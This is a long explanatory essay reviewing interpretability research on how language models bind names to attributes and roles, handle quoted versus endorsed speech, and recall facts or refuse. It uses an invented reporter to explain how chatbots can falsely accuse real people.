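The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with questions such as "Who loves tea?" Attention works only backwards, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about the tea that follows, and the lexical mechanism has nothing there to match with "tea". But the model can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to the name.

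In normal reading all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to force them apart. They ran the model on a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, with the question "What does Ann love?" They then took the activation at the last token of this run and put it into the run about Tim, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism now predicted a different word:

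| What guides the answer after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|
| Positional: the second group | Jam, which is second in the original text |
| Lexical: the name "Ann" | Ale, which Ann loves in the original text |
| Reflexive: the pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing from the second run | Tea |

"Pie" was also the correct answer in the second run, so the swap might have copied the word rather than a pointer to it. The researchers tested this by changing the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text did not mention. The model did not answer "cod" at first, but it did when they made the swap one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word. The activation at the earlier layer therefore contained a pointer, which works only if the text contains a matching word.

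The study tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten. The models consistently relied almost entirely on the positional mechanism for the first and last groups in a list of 20, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 percent of their behaviour. Many of the remaining answers there came from groups close to the one it indicated. The other two mechanisms had more influence in the middle. The reflexive one mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical one when the answer came last.

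Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula for the score of the answer in group *i*:

score(*i*) = w_pos · N(*i*; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [*i* = i_L] + w_ref · [*i* = i_R]

The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, the group that the positional mechanism indicates. Its width, σ, is greater for groups in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if *i* is the group that its mechanism, lexical or reflexive, indicates, and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* set the strength of each mechanism, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the group. For Gemma 2 2B on one task, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the positional mechanism's group scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

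As an example with invented numbers, suppose an article lists what ten people did, with Quill fifth and Renn sixth, and someone asks what Quill did. If the positional signal is blurred (σ = 1.5) and w_pos is 10, position alone gives Quill's own description a score of about 2.7 and Renn's about 2.1. Counting only those two descriptions, the model would attribute Renn's action to Quill 37 percent of the time. Adding a lexical term of 3 for Quill's group would reduce this to about 3 percent. With a sharp positional signal (σ = 0.5), the rate would be about 0.1 percent even without the lexical term.

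### Long lists and long texts

The positional mechanism got worse in the middle of the list as Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the number of groups from 3 to 20. Longer lists also contain more words, so they padded the shorter lists with filler to make them all the same length. The pattern remained largely the same, so the number of names apparently matters more than the number of words. Using probes, they also found that activations for neighbouring groups in the middle overlapped, while those for the first and last groups were easy to tell apart. This resembles the confusion that Feng and Steinhardt produced by placing two tags close together.

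With 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often overlook material in the middle of long documents. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar U-shaped effect of position for one of the signals that CodeLlama-13B uses to track what is in a box.

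*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many pairs a model can handle by increasing the number until recall falls halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. For 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, this happened at between 3 and 24 pairs, and the test could not register more than 24. The median was 3 for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for those trained with newer methods. In a finer comparison of models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew with size, but newer training methods made no detectable difference. A trial report can name more than three people, but commercial chatbots probably run on much larger models.

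A model may also pair the words correctly but then fail to retrieve the right one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* that most errors in their hardest tests came from choosing the wrong candidate, often a recent one. Restating the correct pair near the question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on one long-distance test from 0 to 399 out of 400. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) found in *Legible Failures* that a probe could often read the right pairing from the activations when the model's answer was wrong.

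### How each mechanism could accuse Quill

Each of the three mechanisms could lead the model to attribute the fraud to Quill in a different way. If the positional signal causes the error, the model should confuse her with people whose descriptions are next to hers, and do so more often as the number of people grows. This signal is precise in short lists, so it would be a poor explanation for an error about an article that names only two people.

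The lexical mechanism, which finds what the text binds to "Quill", would fail differently. In most of these experiments, every group in the list uses the same verb, so the model never has to distinguish reporting from committing. In a real article, "Quill reported the fraud" puts "fraud" in Quill's group. A model that retrieved "fraud" without its relation to Quill would wrongly conclude that she committed it. This could happen wherever her name appeared in the article and however many other people were named.

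If the reflexive mechanism causes false accusations, word order should affect how often they occur. Suppose a model is asked "Who committed the fraud?" about the sentence "Quill exposed the fraud that Renn committed." At "fraud", the model has seen Quill's name but not Renn's, so any pointer stored there can lead only to Quill. A pointer to Renn can form at "committed" at the earliest. In "Renn committed the fraud that Quill exposed", Renn's name comes first, so a pointer stored at "fraud" can lead only to Renn. The first sentence should therefore produce more false accusations of Quill than the second. No one appears to have tested this prediction.

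Some articles contain no correct name for the model to retrieve. Gur-Arieh and colleagues simulated something similar by removing the words that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicated. The model then relied on position and chose words scattered around the indicated group. A similar fallback may have caused the errors about the Herald's illustrator and Bernklau. The comparison is loose, because the researchers inserted a pointer from another text, whereas a model that reads about an unnamed defendant may never form a pointer to a name.

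Some evidence also suggests that simple text shouldn't cause any of these failures. When the positional mechanism agreed with whichever of the other two mattered more, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the correct answer. A model would therefore accuse Quill only if something weakened the mechanisms or made them disagree, or if there were a problem that these lists don't include.

### Relations and shared words

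One difficulty is that people in a news story do different things. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts with several relations for each entity, such as where an object was designed and where it was made. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activation at an answer word encoded one number for the entity and another for the relation. These numbers work like the row and column of a table. To find an answer, the model combines them and retrieves the word in that cell.

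The researchers could move the model to another cell. Shifting the relation number lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer for the same entity's next relation. Shifting the entity number led to another entity's answer instead. Either kind of shift could produce the false sentence that Quill committed fraud. The model could retrieve "fraud" from Renn's row, under "committed", or from Quill's row, under "reported" instead of "committed".

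A model may shift more easily between relations with similar meanings. In texts about people's jobs, "works as" and "serves as" had similar codes, and so did "hates being" and "dislikes being", but the two groups were clearly separate. The study did not include verbs about crime. "Reported" and "committed" may be easier to separate because their meanings are very different, but verbs like "exposed", "handled" and "was involved in" may be harder.

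Models can also make mistakes when a sentence links two people to the same word through different verbs. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by one that reverses the roles for drinks. The model has to connect "food" to both people, each with the right verb, just as it would have to connect "fraud" to both people in "Quill reported and Renn committed fraud". Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models from their makers in the test, mostly succeeded.

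Almost all the models did well when each fact had its own sentence, so the difficulty came from sharing the word. They also did much better when the shared word came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The test required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing first might avoid the problem by splitting the sentence into simpler ones, but Bogdan and Lindsey did not test this.

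The same paper warns against reading too much into what a probe finds. In Qwen3-32B, the tokens that describe one character also carry information about the previous character, in a separate form called the "prior-entity slot". If a text described Renn and then Quill, a probe might therefore detect Renn's fraud at Quill's tokens. The model used this second copy to work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But altering the copy had almost no effect when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or who the tall character was. For those questions, the model relied on the tokens that described the character directly.

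### From lists to news pages

Models handle readable stories better than some of these results suggest. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested people and models on short stories in which characters move objects between places, then asked where an object ended up. People had 40 seconds to read each story, and their accuracy on open questions fell from 87 percent with one stationary object to 65 percent with three moving ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect, even on four-object stories, which the human participants were not given. Giving the objects nonsense names made little difference, so the models were not just guessing likely places. The accusations are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to keep track of a few things in prose.

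These stories also came from templates, however, and described where objects were rather than who was responsible for an act. Almost all the evidence on binding has this limitation. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), another study of objects in boxes, acknowledges that such a controlled task may miss mechanisms that operate in natural text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the wording and added filler sentences, but chose filler that gave the model nothing else to bind.

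A news page can refer to one person in several ways. Mara Quill may appear as "By Mara Quill" at the top, "Quill" in a caption and "our reporter" in the text, and the model has to link all three before it can bind an attribute to her. Renn may be "the defendant" in one paragraph and "he" in the next. In the invented passage about Keene and Hall, the pronoun alone determined who was serving a life sentence. The main experiments instead give each person a single short name, usually mention it once before the question, and place the attribute in the same clause as the name.

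Dai and colleagues (2026) came closest to bridging this gap. They looked for their table-like code in a standard collection of real documents and found it in the passages that resembled the texts they had used to identify it. They did not study how a model assigns the numbers when only some of the people in a text take part in the relations, or when someone's role changes partway through. Both are common in court reporting, where a byline names someone outside the story and a witness can become a defendant.

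## Tests of whether models track who did what and what is only quoted

To understand "Quill exposed Renn", a model has to work out who did the exposing. Binding IDs can mark which words belong together, but they don't by themselves record who did what to whom. If the article also quotes insults from Renn's victims, the model has to track that the insults are theirs, not Quill's. Researchers have tested these two abilities separately.

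### Doers and receivers

Linguists call the part someone plays in an event a thematic role. The agent performs the action and the patient undergoes it. Quill is the agent in both "Quill exposed Renn" and "Renn was exposed by Quill", although Renn comes first in the second. A reader therefore needs both the order of the names and the form of the verb to identify the agent.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for thematic roles in the activations of four models: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. BERT was trained only to fill in missing words, and the others only to predict the next word. The test sentences described events that would be equally plausible with the roles reversed, so plausibility gave no clue to who the agent was.

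The first experiment started from 94 simple sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author". The researchers wrote four variants of each, two of which matter most:

- **Same event, different grammar:** "The author was saved by the lawyer"
- **Opposite event, same grammar:** "The author saved the lawyer"

They represented each sentence by a single activation, taken from the full stop at its end or, in BERT, from a special marker at its start. They then compared each variant's activation with the original's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In all four models, the sentence about the opposite event was more similar to the original than the sentence about the same event was.

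People judged the sentences the other way round. About 120 participants rated sentence pairs for similarity on a scale from 1 to 100, without being told to look for agents and patients. They rated the passive version as more similar to the original than the version with the roles reversed. They found the reversed version no more similar to the original than a control sentence that changed the roles, the grammar and the words.

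Roles might still be represented in a small part of the activation that an overall comparison would miss. The second experiment tested this with 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical forms such as "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman". The researchers trained a classifier on ten of the forms to detect whether two sentences had the same giver, then tested it on the other two forms. They repeated this for all 66 possible pairs of test forms.

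The classifier's accuracy was mostly below 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, did slightly better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which forms the researchers held out. About 70 percent of people rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles. This figure and the classifier's accuracy measure different things, since the classifier trained on 9,000 labelled pairs and the people had no training.

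Denning and colleagues got a different result when they trained the same kind of classifier on how strongly each of BERT's 144 attention heads linked the nouns and the verb. With the best head, the classifier was 79 percent accurate, and its accuracy hardly fell when the two sentences had very different grammar. In most sentence forms, this head directed more attention from the verb to the agent than to the patient. The researchers analysed only BERT's heads because BERT, unlike the other three models, can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. It is still unclear whether the models behind chatbots have similar heads.

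### Why a weak signal can be enough

A model may be able to use thematic roles even if they have little effect on the overall similarity of its activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has three independent parts: 10 for the topic and words, +3 for an active sentence or −3 for a passive one, and +1 if the lawyer is the agent or −1 if the author is. The original sentence is then (10, 3, 1), and the similarities are:

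- **Opposite event, (10, 3, −1):** (100 + 9 − 1) / 110 ≈ 0.98
- **Same event in the passive, (10, −3, 1):** (100 − 9 + 1) / 110 ≈ 0.84

The opposite event looks far more similar, as it did in the experiment. Yet a later part of the model could identify the agent every time from the third number alone. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped only the tags, the model's answers reversed, which shows that such a component can matter a great deal.

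The second experiment is harder to dismiss, because a classifier could have detected that third number. But the classifier was linear, so it could have missed roles that the model encodes in a more complicated way. It was also given the activation from only one token per sentence. A model that has to answer "Who saved the author?" can attend to the earlier words again, and may compute the roles only when a question requires them. In Bogdan and Lindsey's tests, almost all the models matched people to verbs correctly when each fact had its own sentence, which suggests that models can use roles in simple text.

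The result for the attention heads is only a correlation and may overstate what BERT uses, because Denning and colleagues did not alter the heads to see whether the model's predictions changed. They also point out that models trained on human feedback, as most chatbots are, may process roles differently.

The test sentences each described a single event, but almost every crime report describes at least two, each with its own agent. In "Quill reported that Renn committed fraud", Quill does the reporting and Renn commits the fraud. A model could assign both roles correctly and still attribute the fraud to Quill if it later treated the agent of "reported" as the agent of everything in the sentence. The experiments can't show how often this happens.

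### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who says "Renn is a crook" uses the word "crook" to describe Renn. Someone who says "The victims called Renn a crook" mentions it, reporting what others said without necessarily agreeing. Mention also includes statements about words themselves, such as "'Crook' has five letters".

The distinction matters for counterspeech, in which people reply to hateful or false posts to oppose them, often repeating part of the original. For example, one person writes that a vaccine is "an experimental gene therapy", and another replies that this claim is inaccurate. A program that classifies posts by their wording may flag both, and a platform that relies on it would then remove the correction along with the false claim.

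Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured this using pairs of harmful posts and replies. The longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged between three and four words. The researchers asked three OpenAI models to decide whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language and, in a separate task, whether the text was hateful, or whether it was misinformation.

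GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite error about 4 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo misread only 7 to 8 percent of the replies, but it mistook 20 percent of the hateful posts and half of the misinformation for mentions. A low error rate on quotations can therefore mean that a model labels too many texts as quotations.

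In the second task, GPT-4 flagged 9 percent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10 percent of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Older tools did worse. Perspective, a widely used service that scores comments for abuse, flagged about 20 percent of the replies to hate speech on two of its three measures. A fake news classifier labelled 98 percent of the corrections as misinformation.

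Gligorić and colleagues argue that mistaking a mention for a use leads models to flag it wrongly. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 percent of the replies it had misread as uses, compared with under 5 percent of those it had recognised as mentions. This is only a correlation, and some replies may be hard to understand in both tasks. For GPT-4, the difference was also clear only for misinformation; for hate speech, it was small enough to be chance.

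GPT-4 also flagged far fewer replies than it misclassified when asked about use and mention, so it evidently often judged a misclassified reply harmless. Denning and colleagues cite this kind of gap as a reason to study activations instead of asking models questions, because a model may handle a distinction correctly in practice without being able to apply the linguist's terms for it, or the reverse.

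Errors were more likely on certain topics. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12 percent of the replies defending Jewish people but under 1 percent of those defending migrants. The models were more likely to classify corrections as misinformation if they contained words such as "vaccine" and "mRNA", while blunt words such as "fake" and "lying" helped the models recognise disagreement. GPT-4 flagged 25 percent of the corrections that contained quotation marks and 10 percent of those that didn't, possibly because people tend to quote the most extreme wording exactly.

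### Explaining the distinction in the prompt

Gligorić and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by changing the prompt. One version added five labelled examples. Another added an instruction that mentioning hateful language to oppose it does not make a text hateful. A third combined both with a request to reason step by step, first deciding whether the text used or mentioned the language. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

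| Prompt | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hateful posts caught | Corrections wrongly flagged | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| With examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| With instruction | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Combined, step by step | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The combined prompt removed more than four-fifths of the false flags on replies to hate speech. GPT-4 still caught nearly as many hateful posts, so it hadn't just become more reluctant to flag anything. The tradeoff was worse for GPT-3.5 Turbo on misinformation, where its false flags fell by 73 percent but the share of real misinformation it caught also fell, by 27 percent. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three small open models with more and less detailed definitions of hate speech, and the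 effect of the prompt again varied between models.

Definitions in a prompt work less reliably when the meaning depends on who is speaking. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups use among themselves with pride or affection. These speakers use the word rather than just mention it, but they don't mean it as an insult. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved the results of GPT-4o and three other systems but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat.

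Some of the improvement was also misleading. Google's ShieldGemma scored better mainly because the added text made it less likely to flag any post, including the derogatory ones. In systems that explained their decisions, the explanations used the definitions' vocabulary whichever label the system chose. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. Similarly, a chatbot told to distinguish reporters from criminals might make the same false accusation but give a better-sounding reason for it.

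### Results from newer tests

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short statements in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Each statement tested a specific skill, such as recognising that a writer quotes hate to oppose it. As in English, the models struggled with counterspeech.

The same problem occurs in ordinary posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares human labels for a random sample of tweets from a single day with the scores of existing hate speech detectors. Many of the harmless tweets with the highest hate scores only mentioned hate speech. In one, the writer asked whether it was a certain political scientist who had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

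Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, extended this work and included GPT-5.1. The model caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of what it flagged was not hateful, partly because only about 0.29 percent of tweets are hateful. Out of 10,000 tweets, about 29 would be hateful, and a detector that caught them all but wrongly flagged 2 percent of the rest would produce about 199 false alarms. The researchers again found that quoted hate caused some errors, but they examined only the mistakes of older classifiers. GPT-5.1's prompt also contained no instruction about quotations, so its results don't show how well it would do with the kind of instruction that helped GPT-4.

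*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested this more directly. A model from MiniMax misjudged 27 of 173 texts (about 16 percent) that quoted hate speech to challenge it. The model wrote in its explanations that the text was quoting someone, but still counted the quoted words against the text. If those explanations reflect how it reached its decisions, the model detected the quotation but failed to take it into account.

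That rate is higher than the 9 percent Gligorić and colleagues found for GPT-4 two years earlier, but the texts and prompts were different, so the comparison is weak evidence about progress. GPT-5.1 is also no longer among the strongest models. The recent results show that some modern systems still make the error, but not how common it is in the best ones.

### From quoted slurs to reported crimes

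When a text quotes a slur or reports a crime, a model has to separate the words from the person using them. If Quill writes that Renn's victims called him a crook, the victims are insulting Renn and Quill is only reporting it. A hate-speech detector that fails to make this distinction treats Quill as the one insulting Renn, and a chatbot that fails to make it could go further and describe her as the crook.

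These are different mistakes. Judging counterspeech requires working out whether the writer endorses the quoted words. Answering a question about Quill also requires working out whom the words describe. Even if Quill agreed that Renn was a crook, it would be false to call Quill a crook. A model that does well on counterspeech may therefore still misread a crime report.

The similarity may still matter when developers try to prevent false accusations. *DART* (2026), which describes a method for training models, reports that hate detectors gave higher scores to correct answers that had to repeat a harmful claim to refute it. Among answers chosen because their hate scores had risen most, the detector flagged 28 percent before training and 68 percent after, although the answers had become more appropriate. Rewriting them to avoid trigger words lowered the share only to 46 percent. A filter for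 accusations could make a similar error with Bernklau, since the true statement that an AI system falsely called him a criminal contains both his name and the accusation.

A model may wrongly conclude that a writer endorses an accusation she only quotes, or that she is the person accused. To test whether these two errors have a common cause, researchers could give a model short passages in which Quill quotes an accusation against Renn. They would ask whether Quill endorses the accusation and, in a separate conversation, whether the passage accuses Quill. If the model tended to get both questions wrong on the same passages, they could look for activations that distinguish quoted words from the writer's own and alter them. If this made both errors more frequent, it would be evidence of a shared mechanism. If it changed only the answers about endorsement, the confusion about who is accused would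 have to arise elsewhere in the model.

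## How a name calls up facts from a model's memory

When ChatGPT accused Brian Hood of bribery, it was most likely using only the question and its weights, so the error probably came from what the model retrieved for his name or from how it chose an answer. Researchers have traced both steps in small open models, mostly with harmless facts about athletes, landmarks and companies.

### From a name to an answer

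Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". For each model they kept about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. They concluded that recall has three steps:

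1. In the early layers, the model adds information about the entity to the activation at the last token of its name. This is called enrichment.
2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", moves to the last token of the sentence.
3. In later layers, attention heads at that last token read the enriched name and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

To check the order in which information reaches the last token, Geva and colleagues stopped that token from attending to certain words and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at a time, since the information might otherwise have got through in one of them. Blocking attention to the name had the largest effect in the middle and upper layers, where it cut the probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45 percent,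 in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last token before the information about the entity does.

The researchers examined enrichment by converting the activation at the end of a name into vocabulary scores. For Joe Montana, the American football player, GPT-J's highest-scoring tokens included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They then measured what share of each name's top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50 percent, whereas the average of the name's initial token vectors scored only about 4 percent in GPT-2. Most of the increase came from the early feed-forward layers. Switching off ten of these in a row cut the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention in the same way cut it by less than 30 percent.

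This measure can't distinguish a fact about someone from a word that just appears near their name. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If a model had learned from Mara Quill's articles, "fraud", "court" and "Renn" might all be among the top tokens for her name, but that would not show whether the model had stored who committed the fraud.

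The third step, extraction, should prevent confusion because it uses the relation to choose among the associated words. In GPT-2, extraction happened mostly in attention. For 68 percent of the sentences, the top token in the attention update of at least one layer was the model's final answer, compared with 31 percent for the feed-forward updates. Just before extraction, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the scores computed from the name's activation, so the choice was far from trivial. In 30 percent of extractions, the researchers found an attention head whose weights linked the name to the answer, so the model apparently stores some associations in attention as well as in the feed-forward layers.

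Each of these sentences had a true answer, and the models gave it. The experiments show how selection works when it succeeds, but not what happens when the model has stored nothing about the person that fits the relation, as with "Mara Quill was convicted of".

### Answers as sums

Selection is also less precise than the three steps suggest. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models reach an answer by adding up several rough signals, many of which would give the wrong answer on their own. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They converted the output of each attention head into logits and split it according to whether the head had read from the name or from the words expressing the relation. This led them to distinguish four kinds of contribution:

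- Subject heads read mainly from the name and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum.
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain" for "is in the country of".
- Mixed heads read from both.
- Feed-forward layers at the last token raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the right one.

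"Italy" scores highest because it is the only word that fits both the name and the relation. Words that fit only one of them still score highly. For the Colosseum prompt, "Albania", another country, came second, and "Rome", where the Colosseum stands, came third. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the model ranked "football" first, "golf" third and "quarterback" fifth.

The finding most relevant to role confusion is that subject heads extract much the same attributes from a name whatever the relation is. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still substantially raises the score of "basketball", even though the answer should be a country. This normally causes no error because nothing else in the prompt supports "basketball".

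Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a test for divisibility by 6. Start at −1.5, add 1 if the number is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and answer "yes" if the total is above zero. The number 12 gets 0.5 and passes, while 4 and 9 each get −0.5 and fail. The test breaks if one signal is too strong. If divisibility by 2 added 2 points instead of 1, the number 4 would also get 0.5 and pass. A name with a very strong association might cause a similar error in a language model.

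The researchers suggest that this imprecision does little harm because converting logits to probabilities exaggerates differences. A wrong word can receive some support as long as the right one ends up well ahead. This is a conjecture about why training produces such a system, and they did not test it.

The study's prompts cover only ten relations, and the researchers kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. They found the same kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, but didn't measure how much each kind matters there. They also describe the boundary around mixed heads as fuzzy. In larger models, relation heads seemed to depend more on the name, so the models behind current chatbots may combine names and relations more precisely.

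### How the sum could accuse Quill

Suppose a model trained on Quill's articles has to complete the sentence "Mara Quill was convicted of". The table gives invented logits for four possible next words. It leaves out mixed heads, which would add to the support from both the name and the relation.

| Next word | Heads reading "Quill" | Heads reading "was convicted of" | Feed-forward layers | Total | Probability |
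|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fraud | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 82% |
| murder | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 7% |
| journalism | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 7% |
| theft | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4% |

Neither the name nor the relation would produce the accusation alone. Without the heads that read "Quill", murder would be the most likely answer at 45 percent, and fraud would get 27 percent. Without the contributions from the relation and the feed-forward layers, journalism would be the most likely at 60 percent, and fraud would get 36 percent. Fraud ranks first when all the contributions are added because it is both linked to her name and a crime, so the model can produce the accusation without storing the statement that Quill committed fraud.

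The same sum would give the right answer for Tobias Renn, whose name is also linked to fraud. A model could therefore answer questions about convicted people correctly without having stored who was convicted. A test that included only convicted people would not reveal the problem.

The example makes the error easier by starting a sentence that assumes a conviction. The question "Who is Mara Quill?" doesn't mention one, so the model would have to write "convicted" itself before it could name the crime. It might be more likely to do so if her name retrieves words such as "court" and "trial". Hood's case may be closer to the example, because his name and the user's question could both have favoured words about bribery.

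### What would refute this explanation

Researchers could test this explanation on an open model that makes the error about a real reporter, or on a model trained on articles by an invented reporter. They could begin with a prompt unrelated to crime, such as "Mara Quill plays the sport of". If subject heads are misfiring, they should still raise the score of "fraud", and raise it more for Quill than for a reporter who writes about gardening. If the score of "fraud" rises only when Quill's name appears with "was convicted of", simple addition is the wrong explanation, and the model may instead have stored the false fact (Quill, committed, fraud).

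In a second test, researchers would switch off the heads that carry "fraud" from Quill's name to the last token. With the invented logits, the probability of "fraud" would drop from 82 to 27 percent. If the model accused her just as often with all of these heads off, the accusation would have to come from elsewhere.

If the two signals are independent, the relation heads should support fraud, murder and theft about as strongly for Quill as for people with no link to crime. If they favour fraud only for Quill, information about her has reached the words "was convicted of". Chughtai and colleagues saw this kind of mixing in many heads, so a real model might fall somewhere between pure addition and a stored false fact. Finding out how training creates either one would require separate experiments on the training data.

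### Names that switch off a refusal

When asked what Quill was convicted of, a chatbot could reply that it has no record of a conviction instead of completing the sentence. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for the part of a model that determines whether it answers or declines.

"Do I Know This Entity?" used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation down into a sum of features. Each feature is a direction in activation space, only a few are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable. The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

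Across all four types of entity, some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another responded to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and to "20 Angry Men", an altered version of the real title. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

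Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features and asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to that feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also large, about twice the size of the activation itself, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally affect the model's answers.

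The features also affected recall. The attention heads that extract attributes attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a known name. A familiar name may therefore contribute to a false accusation both by making a refusal less likely and by increasing the influence of whatever the model associates with the name.

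Researchers found a related mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In chats, features that lead the model to reply that it can't answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the features for known answers, it named a seemingly random sport instead.

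Extending the example with invented logits shows how much this could matter. Suppose a user asks "What was Mara Quill convicted of?", and the four words in the table keep their totals. The model can now also begin with "I", as in "I have no record of that", and this word has a default logit of 7. The probability of a refusal is then about 69 percent. If Quill's name is familiar enough to lower that logit to 3, the probability falls to 4 percent, and fraud becomes by far the most likely answer.

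A model can recognise a name without having the requested fact. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper in his field that other people had written. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. Known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The mistake resembles role confusion, in that the model linked Karpathy's name to a topic and credited him with someone else's work on it.

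Quill may be in a similar position to Karpathy, because her byline could make her name familiar even if the articles contain almost nothing about her. On this view, the reporters most at risk would be those who are neither unknown to a chatbot nor very famous. Chatbots would seldom accuse reporters they had never encountered, because they would decline to answer. They would also seldom accuse very famous reporters, because they would have stored plenty of facts about those reporters' careers. Ferrando and colleagues' results can't confirm this, because they discarded every entity that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. An obscure name also doesn't guarantee a refusal, since ChatGPT accused Arve Hjalmar Holmen of murder although little or nothing about him was public.

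The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is incomplete too. Strengthening its features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it decline a question about Michael Jordan. Asking a model whether it recognises someone is also a poor substitute for examining its internals. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

### Questions that are easy to fill in

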